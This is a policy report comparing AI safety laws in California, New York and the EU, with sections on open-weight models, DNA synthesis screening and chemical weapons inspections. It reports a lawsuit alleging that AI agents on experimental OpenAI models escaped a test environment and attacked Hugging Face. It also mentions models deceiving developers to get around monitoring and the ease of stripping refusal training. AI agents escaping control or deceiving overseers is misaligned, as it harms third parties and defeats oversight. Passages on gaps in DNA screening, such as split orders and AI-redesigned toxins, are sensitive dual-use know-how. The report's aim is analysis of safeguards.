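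- its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that follow from them;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased models against theft;
- its handling of risks from models that it uses internally.

When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

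SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, then requires the company to follow them. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, and help with a weapon counts only once the weapon has caused harm, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the chikungunya request it blocked. This gap is serious because near misses may be most of the evidence a regulator ever gets about a rare and severe danger.

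The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law.

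Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, complaining that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

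The amendments to New York's RAISE Act copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with its computing and revenue thresholds. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from California's SB 53 in several ways.

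- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system, and large developers pay its costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation.
- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California asks only how the company "approaches" it.
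- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.
- The act has no whistleblower section.

The disclosure statement is closer to a business registration than a licence, because it gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and no official assesses the model. The office's power to make rules is probably more important, because it lets New York ask for better information about weapons risks without passing another statute. The state would need to hire or borrow people who understand that information, since a financial regulator is unlikely to have many specialists in fields such as virology.

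### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to control serious risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can update the threshold without a new law.

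Since 2 August 2025, companies with such models have had to notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Meta chose not to sign it in 2025. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show that they meet them by other means.

The Code lists CBRN attacks and accidents as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. A signatory must define risk levels in advance and decide which ones it considers acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators, and reports the results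 to the Commission's AI Office at launch. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. The Code also calls for a report within five days if someone steals a model, even if no one has been hurt.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish companies that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

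| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Training operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

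The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves stronger powers for cases where these are not enough. It also reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. The AI Office may struggle with a large case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

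The EU has since postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The EU took much longer to act than California. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not fine developers of such models until more than five years after the proposal.

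### Biological tests that are hard to compare

The Code leaves companies considerable freedom in how they test for biological risk. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that the resulting evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The choice of baseline alone can change how much a model appears to help. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 used the internet as it was at the time of the trial. An official might also think that two similar models differed greatly if one company reported the rise in novices' accuracy and the other reported an odds ratio, as Zhang and colleagues did.

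GovAI makes nine recommendations, five of which it treats as priorities. Companies should:

- report biological uplift in a standard format;
- evaluate the versions of models that they offer to trusted users;
- report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risks after release.

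Trusted access deserves attention because it involves the most capable versions with the fewest restrictions. Some of Anthropic's customers are exempt from its biology classifiers, so a test of the public version is a poor measure of what those customers can obtain. A standard format would make test results easier to compare, but it would not make a weak test informative.

Some of these recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. New York's new office could also use its rulemaking power to ask for a standard format, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power.

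### One model under all three laws

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion decides on 1 September 2025 to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It starts training in October and releases the model in Europe and the United States on 2 March 2026. The company has signed the EU's Code.

| Date | Law | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | EU | Have notified the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold |
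| 1 January 2026 | California | Publish a safety framework and start following it |
| 2 March 2026 | EU and California | Give the AI Office a report on the model and publish a summary of the risk assessments |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | Have a disclosure statement on file and a published framework |

The company's first duty under EU law arises before training begins, while it can still improve its protection against theft. Its first duty in California arises two months before the launch, and its first in New York ten months after the launch. But if the company had missed the September deadline, the Commission could not have fined it until the following August.

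If the model were trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under either American law. If a company with revenue of only $100 million trained the original model, California and New York would require it to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not to have a safety framework. A startup with wealthy investors can train a very capable model while it has little revenue.

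A specialised model trained only on DNA would fall outside both the California and New York laws, whatever its size, because they cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but neither state adopted one.

If thieves stole the model in October 2026 and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to report the theft under the EU's Code. California would require an incident report only if the theft later led to death or injury, and by then officials could do little to contain it.

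### Reports, inquiries and lawsuits so far

No authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, so the public cannot tell how many incidents have been reported there. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of the reports from January 2027. In Europe, the AI Office has received information from companies since August 2025, but the Commission has not said what it learned about weapons.

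The known allegations of violations come from outside government. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

A second accusation in September concerns weapons more directly. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed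 to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish ratings.

Through those ratings, OpenAI gave the public some information about biological and chemical risks. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it published under the act, and following a different one may not be enough. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three launches as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately.

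California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the platform. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

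The complaint's opening page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the penalty section of SB 53, the state's new AI law. One possible reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It can also count a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

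Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, they show how hard it is for officials to get facts from an unwilling company, even with a subpoena. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a model.

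Federal officials may be looking at similar problems. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### Federal efforts to override state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the provision.

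On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needs Congress or a court to override these laws. By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No federal statute or court ruling appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act since then.

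There is a good case for federal rules on weapons risks. Epidemics cross state borders, and the federal government has classified evidence and weapons laboratories that California and New York lack. Companies would also prefer one deadline for reporting incidents to two. But if Congress blocked the state laws before passing a replacement, companies would have no legal duty in the United States to publish a safety framework or follow it. SB 53 allows for a smoother transition by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under federal rules at least as strict as California's, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

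### Whether disclosure laws change anything

Critics say these laws only require what companies were already doing. SB 53's own findings partly support this, since they describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. So far that looks right, since the public accusations under SB 53 came from a nonprofit that compared OpenAI's documents.

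The critics are largely correct about what the frameworks contain. Anthropic had thresholds for biological weapons more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and the act would not have stopped it from dropping its promise to pause. At most, the act would have required the company to publish its reasons.

Defenders reply that the laws make companies' promises enforceable. When Anthropic missed a testing deadline in 2024, it could give itself more time. If a company missed a similar deadline in its SB 53 framework today, California's attorney general could sue. The laws also add measures that companies had not generally offered, such as regular reports to officials on internal use of their models and, in California, legal protection for safety staff who raise concerns. The EU goes furthest because the Commission can test a model itself and order better safeguards.

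OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the laws matter in practice. In a letter published in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt this proposal. A year later, after its own security incidents, OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

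The defenders' argument depends on someone enforcing the promises, and nobody has yet won a penalty for a broken one. American penalties are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so a fine of that size is unlikely to delay a profitable launch. A lawsuit could hurt the company more by forcing it to hand over internal documents or by worrying its customers.

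Enforceable promises also give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI would have faced no accusation over missing risk tiers if its framework had not mentioned them. California can punish a company for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one, whereas the European Commission can find a company's measures inadequate even if the company has followed them exactly.

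## Open-weight models and the screening of DNA orders

The rules described so far, from Biden's reporting duty to the EU's fines, apply to a small number of companies, and most of the safeguards behind them run on those companies' own computers. People who download an open-weight model can run it without those safeguards. Screening DNA orders works at a different point, because someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence still has to obtain the DNA, whichever model they used for advice.

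### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a user asks Claude or GPT a dangerous question, the model may refuse, a classifier may block the request or the answer, and staff may later close the account. Only the tendency to refuse is part of the model. The classifier and the account records stay with the company, so a downloaded open-weight model comes without them.

Refusals are not secure either. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that also hold its skills, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this training is often easy to reverse and that refusals hardly slowed the institute's own tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can even weaken a model's safeguards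 by accident while training it for a harmless purpose.

Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline in June, but withdrawing an open-weight model removes only the official download. Every existing copy still works. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

### A gap of three to seven months

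Open-weight models would matter less to regulators if they were years behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a general index and found when a public closed model had first reached it. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), with earlier American models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

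| Source | Skill | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

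For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking. The gap may not keep shrinking, because closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. On a test of building exploits for part of a web browser, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which Raschka's comparison leaves out.

Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, the model that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter forced offline in June, on Raschka's index. The index measures general ability, so it does not show that Ergo is as good at finding software flaws, the ability that worried officials. Still, anyone could download a model of similar general ability less than six months after the government shut down Fable 5.

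A rule that keeps a dangerous capability behind one company's safeguards may therefore delay wider access by only a few months. A delay that short, like the 30-day head start in Trump's June order, is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons.

The revenue thresholds in state law can also exclude an important developer such as Z.ai. California and New York impose most of their duties only on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. If its revenue keeps doubling annually, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and those duties could first apply in 2029. Either state might also struggle to enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

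The EU's Code of Practice covers open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but it accepts that developers cannot easily monitor them after release and puts more weight on safeguards before it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw such a model from the European market, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

Regulators could also intervene through the companies that host open-weight models. The largest of these models need data-centre chips (CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers), and many users rely on a hosting company to run them. These companies could add their own classifiers and check their customers. This would stop careless attackers, but a determined one could rent the chips and run a private copy.

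### What testers found when they asked about biology

CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. It answered less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the results do not show whether the answers would work. The results probably understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI left the model's refusal training in place. The assessment reports no tests on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

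SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a broader comparison with similar results, which tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. Models should refuse 398 of these for the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question. The most cautious models refused somewhat more of these, mainly ones close to dangerous topics, so refusing less made models only slightly more useful.

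SecureBio concludes that even the strongest closed-model safeguards provide little practical security if people can freely download a capable, permissive alternative. This is right about a determined attacker, though safeguards may still stop people who use whatever chatbot is at hand. It matters more whether open-weight models can help a novice in a laboratory. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit, but it used closed models from mid-2025. Today's best open-weight models are more capable in general than those were, so the result may not apply to them.

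Some developers do test for dangerous capabilities before releasing weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI describes training its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and it added little to what other open-weight models could do. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly on that evidence.

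This is a better test than checking whether an unaltered model refuses. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Filtering is harder to reverse than refusal training because the model never learned the material, though someone with suitable data could still train the model on it. Filtering also makes the model less useful to biologists.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies an open release by arguing that the model adds no frontier risk beyond what already exists. Total risk can grow even if every release passes that test, because each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by setting their thresholds against fixed baselines, the tools available in 2023 for Anthropic and in 2021 for OpenAI. A regulator could require a fixed baseline for open releases too, but a developer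 would object, with some justification, that withholding its model achieves nothing if an equivalent is already public.

### The case for openness

Open weights have several benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and no company can later change or withdraw the model. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, need the parameters for some of their work. Open models are also cheaper to run, which helps attackers as well as defenders. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

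Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of open models that large companies have little reason to pursue. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Small, specialised models like these pose little weapons risk, so they are a reason not to restrict all open models, but they don't justify releasing the most capable ones.

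A national ban would also reach only domestic developers. If the United States had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Özcan and colleagues want something between a ban and unrestricted release, with developers allowed to open a model further as they show that the risks are under control. This approach is sensible for any one company, but keeping the most dangerous models from circulating would require agreement between countries, including China.

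### How a provider screens an order

Governments can instead control a physical material, synthetic DNA. Biologists routinely order it from companies, which build it from a sequence the customer submits online. Many laboratories also have benchtop synthesizers, which make shorter pieces on site. Screening an order takes several steps.

1. The customer submits the sequence, which is a string of the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks.
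2. The provider's software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern" from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks at what the sequence does and whether harmless organisms have it too.
4. The provider checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
5. The provider then ships the DNA or refuses. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities and keeps a record.

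The third step is necessary because related organisms share many genes. For example, a harmless soil bacterium shares long stretches of DNA with the one that causes anthrax. The 2024 US framework therefore counted a sequence as dangerous only if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin and no unregulated organism also had it. According to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the definition was due to include, from October 2026, sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity even if they come from unregulated organisms.

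Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, so the customer check serves much the same purpose as AI companies' trusted-user programmes. But DNA providers have an advantage because they know exactly what they are selling and where they are sending it, while an AI company has to infer a user's purpose from a conversation.

### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 policy

The DNA synthesis industry began screening orders before any government told it to. In 2009, leading providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting problems (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The revision also covered topics such as the makers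 of benchtop synthesis machines, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

Concern about AI then led the US government to turn guidance into a condition of funding. In an executive order of October 2023, Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework, and OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024. It required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from providers that screened. This was much quicker than legislating because the government can attach conditions to its grants without a new statute.

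Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the framework stayed in place until 5 May, when another executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward for screening after that order as uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the May order's deadline.

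| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies the screeners and tests the suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Buyers must use makers that follow the framework | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

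The 2026 policy applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) and requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The requirements take full effect in October 2027, 17 years after the first federal guidance.

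Under the earlier system, a buyer had little way of knowing whether a supplier's screening worked. NIST fixes this main weakness by taking over verification, but it has to do so with whatever funding it receives. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

### The bills to cover private buyers

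The 2026 policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but those without federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. A president cannot close this gap by attaching conditions to grants. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clear authority to regulate all synthesis. The May 2025 order had called for legislative proposals within 180 days.

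Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to the private market. Neither had become law by early December 2026. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027, but sponsors would have to reintroduce them because unfinished bills lapse. Under NTI's plan, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to issue binding rules for every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, and would review those rules every two years. Private buyers would therefore be unlikely to face a binding rule before 2028.

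Unlike many proposed rules on AI models, mandatory screening of DNA orders has the support of much of the industry it would regulate. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains this support by noting that responsible companies already pay for screening, while competitors that skip it can charge less. A universal rule would remove that advantage, because a company that refused to screen would lose access to American customers. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

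The goals that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030 help show why coverage matters. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen and that 90% of those would catch a particular order. The chance that a randomly chosen provider stops it is

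0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A person who tried three providers would have a 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%, chance of getting past at least one. This assumes that nobody acts on the first refusal. If providers report refusals to the FBI, the person has a 72% chance of being reported on the first attempt, so reporting may matter as much as refusing.

### Screening in Europe

Britain's science department published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. If they keep the requirement, it would cover private buyers, whom the American policy leaves out. The United States has moved faster on publicly funded research, where it could use grant conditions.

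*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with efforts in the EU, Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that the US market could spread screening without a treaty. A foreign provider that wants American customers would have to meet American standards. This would probably work for large exporters, but small providers that sell only in their own countries would have no reason to change.

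### How Microsoft and the providers repaired a gap

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI tools can now design proteins whose sequences look quite different and might still work the same way. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that they had used such tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins. Some screening software that DNA providers relied on missed many of the new versions. The team made none of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

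The researchers alerted the makers of the screening software, along with government and biosecurity specialists, and worked with them on repairs. Providers received the improved software before the study came out. The new version caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team also kept its most sensitive data out of the paper and arranged for a biosecurity nonprofit to decide who could see the data.

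Computer security researchers have long handled software flaws this way. The approach suited DNA screening because a few software makers supply many providers, so one repair could protect a large part of the market. It also resembles the work on the nuclear classifier, because in both cases people who understood the threat improved a company's filter without publishing what would help an attacker. No regulator had to order the repair, but it depended on researchers choosing to report the problem, and an update has no effect at a provider that does not screen orders.

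The next fix may have to be built into the design tools. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A provider could use the mark to tell where a design came from. But a missing mark would prove little, because an attacker could use a tool that does not add one. NTI also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, so that finding such gaps no longer depends on volunteers.

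### What screening does not reach

王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the 2026 policy but warns that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. No supplier would then see the whole sequence. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a central system that could compare orders across the industry. This would address the problem directly, but it would gather many companies' confidential designs in one place, so it would need strong protection against theft.

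Benchtop machines are another gap because the new policy covers only those sold from now on. Machines already in laboratories can keep running without the new controls. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. The Belfer Center wants a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with a check on each buyer and a record of each resale. That would help with future sales, but officials would still have to find the machines that people already own.

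Some routes to a biological weapon need no synthetic DNA. Pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory collections, an insider may have access to both, and scientists can alter an organism's genes without building new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University therefore calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

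Screening DNA orders does little to stop other CBRN weapons. It can catch an order for the gene for a protein toxin such as ricin, but nerve agents can be made without DNA, and nuclear and radiological weapons depend on materials that DNA companies don't sell. For nerve agents, the nearest equivalent to a DNA provider is a chemical supplier, which can check who is buying the ingredients and why.

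## The Chemical Weapons Convention and what international bodies can ask of AI companies

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997, companies that make chemicals that could be used to produce nerve agents have been open to international inspection. The CWC was the first arms control treaty to bring a large civilian industry under inspection, and people who want an international system for AI often cite it as a model.

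### How the inspections work

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It is hard to enforce because nearly all the chemicals used to make them also have civilian uses, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). One solvent in ballpoint pen ink, for example, is also used to make mustard agent. The treaty therefore divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer civilian uses.

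| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Weapons agents and their closest ingredients | Possible agents and other key ingredients | Older agents and other ingredients |
| Commercial use | Low or none | Low to moderate | High |
| Yearly production that a company must report | 100 grams | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 30 tonnes |
| Yearly production that brings routine inspections | 10 kilograms | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
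| Notice before a visit | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours |

Suppose a company makes 250 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. It reports this to its government, which must send the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) within 90 days of the end of the year. Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes, OPCW inspectors can visit it for up to 24 hours, at most twice a year, to check that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons. A government that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member country, though none appears to have done so.

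The convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules, so a new nerve agent designed with AI would be illegal from the start. Changing the schedules takes longer. Members first added chemicals to them in 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. An AI law could similarly combine a permanent ban with an adjustable list.

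### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

In the 1920s, part of the American chemical industry successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over the use of napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations.

The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began supporting a global ban in 1978, for three reasons according to the Office of Technology Assessment. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also preferred helping to shape the treaty to having diplomats write it without them, and they expected that opposing a ban would look terrible.

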